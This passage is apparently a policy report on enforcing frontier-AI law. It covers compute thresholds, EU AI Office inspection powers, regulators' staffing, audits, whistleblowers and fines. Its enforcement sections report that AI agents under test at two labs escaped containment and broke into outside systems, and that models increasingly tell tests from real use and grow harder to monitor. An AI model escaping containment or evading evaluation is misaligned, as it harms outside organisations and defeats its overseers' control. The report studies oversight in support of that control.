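| Who can move the line | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state agency |

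The EU's training-compute threshold was close to outside estimates for GPT-4, the strongest public model when negotiators settled the text. The threshold in California's SB 53 dates from 2023, when Biden's reporting rule used it. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, had the same threshold but would have let a state agency change it starting in 2027. SB 53 dropped that power, which made the threshold harder to update.

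### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by the same factor each year, then:

compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ (yearly improvement)^years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Over 18 months that is a factor of 6^1.5, or about 15, so a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start would need about 7 × 10^23 FLOP at the end. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

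| Improvement per year | Compute needed after 18 months for what once took 10^25 | Time until the need falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 6.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^22 | 7 months |

In the seven-stage example, 24 months passed between the vote on the law and the first sanction. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of 36 in that time. By the time anyone could enforce the law, its threshold would need to be about 3 × 10^24 to catch models as capable as today's 10^26 models.

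The governor signed SB 53 almost 15 months ago. On the same estimate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train then would take about 10^25 now.

This would matter less if the leading labs had used their better methods to train much larger models, which would still be above the line. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes training done after the initial run.

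A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore misses most of the year's new models from one of the world's strongest labs, though it may still cover the lab itself. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest model, Fable 5, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make Anthropic a "frontier developer" under California's SB 53. But SB 53 requires a safety report only when a developer releases a frontier model, so Anthropic could release its models below the threshold without one. Nesov also guesses that this year's new methods cut the compute needed to a third, in which case a lab could now match Fable 5 with about 10^26 FLOP, right around the threshold.

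Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the July attack by OpenAI's agents outside regulation (凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the proposal more credible, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is more efficient while the labs keep their figures secret.

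### The argument over lowering the line

In October, David Sacks warned that a bill Anthropic had drafted with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that leading frontier models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). According to Anthropic figures that Kaplan published four days later, most of the company's 2026 models take less than ten times the proposed threshold and may not exceed it at all.

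Sacks's argument is stronger about the future. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so more startups will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP, and many of their models will be far behind the frontier. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models from efficient labs while covering harmless ones from other developers. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but also more of the harmless ones. A second test, such as one based on revenue, can protect small companies. SB 53 already applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

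### Computation the thresholds leave out

Both laws count the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but not the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, known as inference. This gap is growing because, as Bengio and colleagues found, gains increasingly come from work after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

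Distillation leaves another gap, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with far less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among several ways to stay below a threshold, along with fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the process cost more than $5 million, which closed part of the gap without covering low-budget work such as student projects.

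*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding inference to the measure by taking a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This would track a model's ability better, but it would make a poor legal trigger. Customers often decide how long a model works on a problem, so a developer that had been complying could break the law because a customer asked a harder question.

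For now, a compute threshold is an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, though a model below it isn't necessarily safe. *The Closing Window* warns that even this use may not last. If a single consumer graphics chip could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulators could no longer catch such models by watching large computing centers.

### Ways to keep a rule current

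Every remedy makes the law less predictable, slower or easier to abuse.

| Remedy | Cost in legal certainty | Cost in delay | Room for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency updates the threshold | A company may not know the line when it plans a model | Months in the EU, often years in the United States | Officials can move the line to hit a company they dislike |
| Capability tests | A company learns its duties only from the result | Testing has to wait for a working model | Developers can hide abilities, and officials can pick the test |
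| Company-spending tests | Small, since accounts show the figure | Up to a year, if the test looks back at past spending | Companies can split up or move costs |
| Review and expiry | Large as the expiry date approaches | A new vote each time | Opponents can end a law by blocking its renewal |
| Built-in learning | Companies know what triggers a revision but not what follows | The law waits for data | Whoever reports the data can shape it |

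**Agency updates.** The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold through a delegated act, a detailed rule that amends minor parts of a law without a new vote. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 2.4 in those six months, so the Commission should set the threshold lower than the level it wants when it starts the process. Critics worry that such powers weaken democracy. According to Verfassungsblog, however, either institution can block a delegated act or take the power back, and timely rules also help make a law legitimate. Schrepel finds the process slow and political in practice, and the threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026.

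American agencies move more slowly. Dickinson writes that added procedures and legal risks have led many of them to avoid making formal rules and issue informal guidance instead, which is quicker but less open and less accountable. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, so Congress has even more reason to say plainly that an agency may move a threshold. Congress could limit abuse by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and apply the same threshold to all companies. It could also let a company finish a training run under the threshold that applied when the run began, though that would give companies a reason to start runs early.

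**Capability tests.** Testing what a model can do is closer to the purpose of the law than counting calculations, but agreeing on a measure is hard. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A lab could stay within the limit and still make its model far more capable.

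Tests of finished models avoid that problem, but models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. The tests also come too late to protect against an accident during training. They work best when a compute threshold determines which models to test and the strictest duties apply only to those that turn out to be dangerous. A developer would then know in advance that its model would be tested, though not how it would do.

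**Company spending.** SB 27, the California bill to slow automated research, would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues report that the $1 billion includes computing and staff pay. A large lab cannot get below the spending threshold just by training more efficiently, because it will probably spend the savings on more research. Companies that have already trained a model above 10^25 FLOP will continue to meet the second condition. However, that condition could exclude a newcomer that spends heavily on many small models, and the bill also exempts some smaller models.

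The spending line is also poor at covering companies that reach a dangerous capability after others have. If the cost of matching today's frontier keeps falling, a lean company could reach such a capability for well under $1 billion. But spending tests are good at covering the first companies to do so, and those companies matter most for a law against fully automated research.

A review clause requires someone to check whether the law still works. SB 53 requires a state agency to advise on its definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. Before that first deadline, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lawmakers also want to revisit the law less than a year after it took effect, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts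 as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). But only a new statute can change the number in the definition, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so correcting one outdated definition may require action by three legislatures.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the law ends if they do nothing. That suits emergency powers, though Congress kept renewing those in the PATRIOT Act. It suits frontier safety rules less well, because a deadlocked legislature would let the protection lapse without anyone deciding that the danger had passed, and companies might delay compliance in the hope that the law would expire. A safer clause would keep the duties and let only the threshold expire, with a lower one replacing it unless legislators choose another.

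**Built-in learning.** Schrepel wants laws to provide for collecting data on their own effects and to require a revision when the data reach a set level, such as a certain number of incidents or a certain cost to small firms. Companies would report in a machine-readable form. Revisions could make the law lighter as well as stricter, and everyone would know in advance what would trigger one.

The proposal suits harms that happen often. Fifty discriminatory hiring tools would be a useful signal that a rule needs revising, but nobody should wait for a set number of AI catastrophes before revising one. Companies could also underreport incidents and overstate costs, since both would help them. A trigger saves little time if the revision then has to pass through parliament like any other bill.

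For frontier AI, the trigger could be a measurement that changes before anyone is harmed. When the law passed, an agency could record how models just above the compute threshold scored on a set of tests. Once a model below the threshold matched those scores, the agency would have to lower the threshold by a fixed factor. It would need to keep the tests secret and replace them regularly, and it would need the labs' compute figures, which they mostly withhold. But officials would have less freedom to choose when to lower the threshold or where to set it, and no legislature would have to guess in advance how fast efficiency will improve.

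SB 27 gives officials much more freedom by letting them decide how its limits on AI research change over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, says in *RTFB* (2026) that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks self-improving AI may be less than a year away.

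## How a regulator finds out whether AI companies comply

A regulator can't enforce even a well-drafted rule until it can tell that a company has broken it. In the seven-stage example, hiring the regulator's staff and finding a breach took 10 of the 54 months. Frontier AI may take longer, because the conduct that matters most can happen on a company's own computers and leave no trace outside. A regulator needs people who understand the technology, a legal right to see models and records, information about where to look, and reliable tests. The European Union's AI Office has some of the strongest such powers in the world, and its first four months of using them are the best evidence so far of how detection works.

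### What the AI Office can demand

Only the Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. On August 2, 2026, it gained three powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as a sequence of increasingly forceful steps.

| Article | What the office can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | At any time, if it states its reasons |
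| 92 | Test a model, itself or through outside experts | When documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Make a company comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information.

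Testing is the most valuable of these powers for detection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, as well as every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so that the company can't learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on August 10, eight days after the powers took effect.

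In its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe asked for a more cautious regulation, with stronger rights of defense and better protection for the models. The security worry is reasonable, since every extra copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. The final text requires experts to follow security protocols and gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. In an emergency, though, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if it sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

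### The people who do the checking

The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other counts are slightly higher. A Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) said the AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

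If the EU's AI Office divided 38 people equally among ten companies, each would get fewer than four. The European Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The office's safety and compliance units now have 72 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted them to have at least 200.

Creating more posts would not solve the whole problem, because they are hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Its staff must be EU citizens, and officials feel pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs before they get an answer. The post of lead scientific adviser, now held by Alessandro Abate of Oxford, was still vacant at least nine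 months after applications closed in December 2024. The seven-stage example allowed only six months to hire everyone.

Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It started with more than twice the funding of the EU's AI Office, pays above normal civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality. It has the examiners that the AI Office lacks but few of that office's powers, because no British law lets it compel a lab to cooperate.

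The AI Office can get some expertise from its Scientific Panel, 60 independent specialists who can alert it to systemic risks. The implementing regulation lets the Commission appoint panel members to test models without running a new selection process. That should help more with a single investigation than with routine supervision of every lab.

National authorities are further behind. Each member state had to name a single contact point for the Act by August 2, 2025, but the Commission's list had only eight of the 27 by March 2026, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). The delay mostly affects the rules on uses such as hiring and lending, which national authorities enforce, and does not hold up the rules on frontier models. However, the 2026 amendment also put the AI Office in charge of many products that companies build on their own models, which gives the same small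 staff more to do.

### The AI Act's first test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into outside organizations' systems. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog. The Act's duties had applied for almost a year, but the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer questions until August 2, days after the disclosure.

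On August 24 the office sent its first formal information requests to makers of general-purpose models. Companies whose models pose systemic risks got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests about the incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that Brussels had demanded information from the two companies.

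The Scientific Panel helped write some of the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Asking for every breach was sensible because some cases may not have been published. The office still depends on the companies for the answers, though it can seek a fine if they mislead it.

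The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether that exemption covers an escape during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it does. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the European market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

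Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural, at least for the model that escaped, but the Commission has another argument. Article 55 requires companies with systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing those models, as well as from selling or using them. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell such models in Europe, so their failure to contain a test could breach a duty they already had. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the case who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission pursues that argument, a court may have to decide how it fits with the exemption.

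If the office can act only after a model escapes, it cannot use the Act to supervise automated AI research that stays inside a lab, however dangerous that research becomes.

On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal proceedings could open in December or January. That would be about as fast as the Commission moved under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The largest platforms' duties began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, that December. But in 2026 the companies announced the incidents themselves, so the AI Office didn't have to discover them. The office would probably need longer than the four months in the seven-stage example to find and prove a breach that a company kept quiet.

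### What American regulators can see

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines models through voluntary agreements with companies. It has no statutory power to demand a model or a document, so a company can refuse or set conditions. Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and the US body has always been much smaller than its British counterpart. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. Even $84 million would be less than the £100 million (about $135 million) that the British institute started with.

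The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents. Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC sent legal demands about safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, days after the EU asked its own questions. The FTC can investigate deception or unfair treatment of consumers, but it has no frontier safety rules to check the labs against.

The states get some information without having to ask for it. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that covers research inside a lab. But the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so a serious hack by an AI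 that its developer has lost control of might not qualify. The office usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect models. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners are used to companies with complicated records and good lawyers, but they will have to learn about AI.

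### Self-reporting

Companies know more about their own research than anyone else, so their reports can cover things no outsider would think to ask about, such as how much research AI does without supervision. Self-reporting also needs the least preparation. It has already begun in Europe and California, and an agency with the power to request information can add a question within weeks.

A company can leave problems out of its reports, either to hide them or because it hasn't noticed them. The Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. Even figures reported honestly can mislead. The Institute for Progress points out that Anthropic's own tests suggest its recent Mythos models put AI on a faster trend, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. A regulator that saw only one set of results could set the wrong deadline for its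 rules.

Three advocacy groups asked EU leaders in November to address this problem. In their open letter, which Uuk summarizes, the groups say that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify companies' claims about computing use and test results. The AI Office already has the legal power to investigate many of these claims, but it would need more staff to do so routinely.

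### Outside audits

An auditor compares what a company did with what it promised or what the law requires. In an AI lab, that could mean checking whether staff ran the required tests before using a new model for research, and whether anyone changed the results. Audits are good at finding violations of procedures but worse at finding dangers the procedures don't cover. A company can also change a great deal between audits.

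An auditor that the company chooses and pays may not be independent, because it may not want to lose a client. Qualified people are also scarce. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators able to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's staff. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have.

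METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a first audit of one cooperative company could take about three months. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire auditors by December 31, 2026. Audits that let a regulator compare companies would take longer, because the auditors would need common standards. An audit required by law could also give regulators the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, while keeping it from rivals.

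### Evaluators embedded in companies

An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could see unreleased models and experiment records, and ask researchers what they are doing. If a lab started letting AI agents plan and run experiments without human review, the evaluator might notice within days. An auditor might find out months later, and a regulator reading reports might never find out.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company may still not see everything. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, although federal examiners worked at the bank full time. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of some of its reports to the examiners. AI labs restrict their most sensitive projects to small groups, so they could keep evaluators away from the work that matters most. Evaluators who spend years alongside a lab's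 staff may also become reluctant to accuse them.

To reduce these risks, a government could pay the evaluators, rotate them between companies and require each company to give them a full list of its projects. It could also let evaluators report to the regulator without first showing the company their report.

A willing company can start within weeks, as Anthropic did. The United States would need a statute to make every lab do so, and even on a fast timetable the SAFE AI Act would not become law until about December 2027. In the EU, the implementing regulation allows employee-level access for a particular evaluation but does not provide for inspectors who stay in a lab permanently.

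### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can reveal what a company deliberately left out of its reports and tell a regulator which documents to demand. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office opened a tool in November 2025 that lets employees, contractors, shareholders and managers report anonymously in any official EU language.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the office's two other channels. Anyone can complain about AI systems that the office supervises, and companies that build on someone else's model can report the model's maker. Both channels require people to identify themselves, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. These channels are more likely to produce evidence about finished products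 than about secret research, because most people who use them will never have been inside a lab.

Whistleblower channels already exist, but a regulator can't control when, or whether, anyone uses them. Employees may fear losing their jobs or valuable shares. Many of the people who know most work in California, where European protection against retaliation may not help them. SB 53's own protections mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer in another role who sees something alarming may have to rely on more general employment law. Automation will make whistleblowing even less reliable, because fewer people will see what AI does as it takes over more of the research.

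### Records of computing use

Large training runs need many chips for a long time, so records of computing use can help a regulator find one that a company did not declare. The length of a run is roughly:

days = total calculations ÷ (chips × calculations per chip per second × 86,400)

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations (FLOP) a second. With 100,000 of them, a company could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and a run of 10^25 in about three. A regulator probably couldn't spot the shorter run in a busy data center's monthly electricity bill, so it would need detailed records of which chips worked together and when.

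A regulator can learn little from such records about what the computation was for. AI agents doing research mostly use finished models to write code and plan experiments, which can look much like answering customers' questions in the records. This is a serious problem for limits on research computing like those in SB 27, because the regulator would have to know which work counts as research, and the company has a reason to label research as something else. Comparing the records with samples of the code and the researchers' plans would help, but that also requires access to the lab.

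A government with the legal power could require labs and cloud companies to keep detailed logs within months. Making the logs hard to fake will take longer. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry that would develop verification technology and run prize competitions. The consortium would also coordinate hardware testbeds and the construction of a fully verifiable data center. These are mostly plans for research and prototypes, so a regulator could not count on the technology in 2027.

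### Whether inspectors can keep up with the labs

An inspector doesn't have to be able to build a frontier model to check whether a company complies, even if, as critics of regulation often argue, officials can never match the companies' expertise. The salary gap makes that argument plausible, and for original research it is probably true. Since the late 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and moved them on after several years so that they don't become too close to the operators. These inspectors check the plant's equipment and records against a license that other specialists have already examined, so they don't need to be better at running a reactor than its operators.

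Boeing's 737 MAX is a good example for the critics. The Federal Aviation Administration had far more specialists than any AI regulator has now, but it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software involved, and that the agency had failed in its oversight. More expertise might have helped the agency ask better questions, but it also needed the information Boeing withheld and more independence from the company.

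AI regulators can reduce the gap in expertise by checking facts that take little skill to verify, such as whether a lab tested a model before using it internally or whether a person approved an experiment. Judging whether the model is safe is much harder, especially when it can detect that it is being tested, and officials will often need help from scientists who work for the labs or used to. Nuclear inspectors had decades to learn about plants that changed slowly, while an AI lab may change its methods before a new inspector has finished training.

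Governments should therefore start hiring before their laws pass. Britain did this in 2023 when it set up its AI Safety Institute, although it had no AI law to enforce. If Parliament passes one, the institute can lend experienced staff to the new regulator from the first day.

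## Whether penalties work against rich companies and across borders

Once a regulator has proved a breach, it still has to make the company stop. The seven-stage example allowed two months for this, which is realistic for an emergency order but far too short for a large fine. Several of Europe's biggest privacy fines are still in dispute seven or eight years after the first complaint. A company that expects to pay late or not at all has less reason to obey.

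### From a breach to a penalty

The European Commission can begin by negotiating. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" in which a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding. This may be the quickest way to change what a company does, because companies rarely appeal against their own promises. If talks fail, the Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

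The European Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines for giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

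| Law | Maximum fine | Who acts | Power over the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The attorney general, through a court | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The attorney general, through a court | Developers need a current disclosure to operate in the state |

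American legislators first proposed larger fines. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators also cut the maximum fine in SB 53, which had been $10 million. New York cut its maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

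The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to publish a required document, make false statements about risk, fail to report an incident or break their own safety frameworks. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes. The attorney general could add up several violations, but would need 1,500 of them to reach $1.5 billion, or 3% of that revenue. Fines this small work mainly by creating a public record that a company broke its commitments, which may matter to its customers and to anyone who later sues it.

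New York has one stronger tool. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure and paid its share of oversight costs. The state can fine it $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure. But the disclosure covers names, addresses and owners, so it helps the state find a company, not judge whether its model is safe.

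### A worked example of deterrence

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed a simple way to think about punishment. Someone who cares only about money will break a rule if the gain is larger than the expected penalty:

expected fine = chance of being fined × size of the fine

Under the AI Act, a hypothetical company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined at most 3% of that, or €1.5 billion. If the company sees a 20% chance of that fine, the expected fine is 0.2 × €1.5 billion = €300 million. Breaking the rule to release a model early is profitable if the company gains more than that. If an early release earns an extra €10 million a day, the company has a financial incentive to break the rule for a head start of more than 30 days.

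Delay weakens the fine because the company can invest the money until it has to pay:

value today = expected fine ÷ (1 + yearly return)^years of delay

The table assumes that the company earns 10% a year on its money and that the fine carries no interest.

| When the company pays | Expected fine in today's money | Head start that breaks even | Chance of a fine needed to deter a €300 million gain |
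|---|---|---|---|
| At once | €300 million | 30 days | 20% |
| After 5 years | €186 million | 19 days | 32% |
| After 8 years | €140 million | 14 days | 43% |

A regulator can make up for delay by catching more offenders, but it would need more staff. Legislators can get much of the same effect more cheaply by charging interest on fines from the date of the breach.

These figures probably make the law look stronger than it is, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. The largest fine so far under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue the previous year, and the GDPR allows up to 4%.

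Becker's model leaves out bad publicity and staff anger, both of which make a breach less attractive. But it also leaves out the main reason a frontier lab might break a safety rule. A lab that believes it is close to automating AI research may think that whoever gets there first will dominate the industry, and a fine capped at 3% of turnover can't outweigh that. If the breach causes a catastrophe, the company may not have enough money to pay for the damage, so liability deters too little.

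### How long fines have taken

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough to show what happens to large fines. Like the AI Act, it ties the maximum fine to worldwide turnover.

| Case | Complaint or inquiry | Fine | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, consent for advertising (France) | May 2018 | €50 million, January 2019 | Highest administrative court upheld it, June 2020 |
| Amazon, targeted advertising (Luxembourg) | May 2018 | €746 million, July 2021 | Court set it aside, March 2026 |
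| Meta, targeted advertising (Ireland) | May 2018 | €390 million, December 2022 | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| WhatsApp, informing users (Ireland) | December 2018 | €225 million, August 2021 | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| TikTok, data transfers to China (Ireland) | September 2021 | €530 million, April 2025 | High Court upheld it, June 2026 |
| Google, location data (Ireland) | 2018 | €403 million, September 2026 | A court must still confirm it |

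The French case took 25 months from the first complaint to the final judgment, so a large fine doesn't have to take a decade. France could act alone because Google had not yet made its Irish office responsible for European users' data. Most later cases against American companies went to Ireland, where many of those companies have their European headquarters.

The complaints behind the Google location case go back to 2018, according to the Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, calls Ireland a bottleneck and sees the case as more proof of the country's enforcement problem. But Luxembourg has been slow too. The court there sent the Amazon case back to the regulator almost eight years after the complaint, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026*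 (2026).

CMS, a law firm, counted about €6.11 billion in GDPR fines across Europe up to March 1, 2026. Ireland had imposed most of those fines by value. By September, its fines totaled about €4.5 billion, but companies and public bodies had paid barely €20 million, less than half of 1%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

The reason is that under Irish law, nobody has to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect while an appeal is under way, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. Small organizations rarely appeal, so by April the regulator had collected €5,000 from a credit union and €110,000 from a city council. Of the €20 million collected, €17 million came from a single fine on Meta, and every larger fine was still under appeal.

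An unpaid fine can still affect a company. The Irish Times' *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026) suggests that Meta expects to pay a great deal eventually. That gives its managers some reason to avoid new fines, though the company can use the money until it pays.

The AI Act avoids some of these problems for frontier models. The Commission imposes the fines itself, so a company cannot pick its regulator by choosing where to put its European office. A company that appeals a Commission fine normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, which makes collection much more certain.

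The Commission can be slow too. Competitors complained about Google's shopping service in 2009, the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017, and the final judgment came in September 2024, almost 15 years after the first complaint. The Commission was quicker with the social network X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025 under the EU's law on online platforms, two years after opening the case. If the AI Office opened a case in January 2027 over the 2026 break-ins by AI agents and took as long, it would issue the fine in January 2029. By then, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, companies would probably have had superhuman AI researchers for more than a year.

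### Why an order to stop may matter more

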